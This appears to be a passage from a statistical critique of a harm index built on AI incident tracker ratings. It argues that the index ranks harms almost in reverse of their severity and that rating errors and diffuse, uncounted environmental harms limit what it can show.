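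The harms with the lowest ratings have the highest index, with one small exception. The paper's alternative index, which uses volumes instead of distances, ranks all ten harms in exactly the reverse order of their direct ratings. When most ratings are 1, each incident that causes harm moves a rating to a higher level, which makes the counts more even across levels and lowers the index. Environmental harm would therefore rank lower on the index if more incidents damaged the environment.

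Giudici and colleagues warn that higher values do not by themselves mean that a harm is more severe, more prevalent, more important to society or affects more people. They recommend also considering AIH and other information. But they also suggest that the index can help identify harms that "may require greater attention in mitigation planning". The warning is correct but too weak for these data, because here the index ranks harms almost exactly from least to most severe. A government that used it to set priorities would start with the harms that appear least often in the records.

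The gap between the top two places, about a dozen incidents per pathway, is also small compared with the errors in the ratings. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating that differs from a human's by one or two points, though errors were less common for harms with quantitative criteria. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the study classes as "fair".

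Severity ratings could not be compared directly across types of harm even if every rating were correct. Mylius, who built the classification tool, does not claim that a given level means the same for different types of harm. A 3 for financial loss may be more or less severe than a 3 for physical injury.

A low count in the tracker does not prove that AI does little environmental damage, because the scale rates individual incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative states that the scale misses diffuse harms that build up across many events. Electricity use by data centres, for instance, would rarely appear as a single incident. There may be good reasons to prioritise environmental harm, but they have to come from other data.

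Leaving out the ratings of 1 would remove the absences from the index, but a harm with only one higher-rated incident would then look as concentrated as possible.

The number of incidents rated above 1 is easier to interpret. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated exactly 1, so at most 332 are rated higher. For direct environmental harm, the earlier version of the tracker had one incident rated above 1. That count is compatible with a long-run average of 0.03 to 5.6 incidents over the same period, but even 5.6 is far below the financial figure unless very few of those 332 were real.
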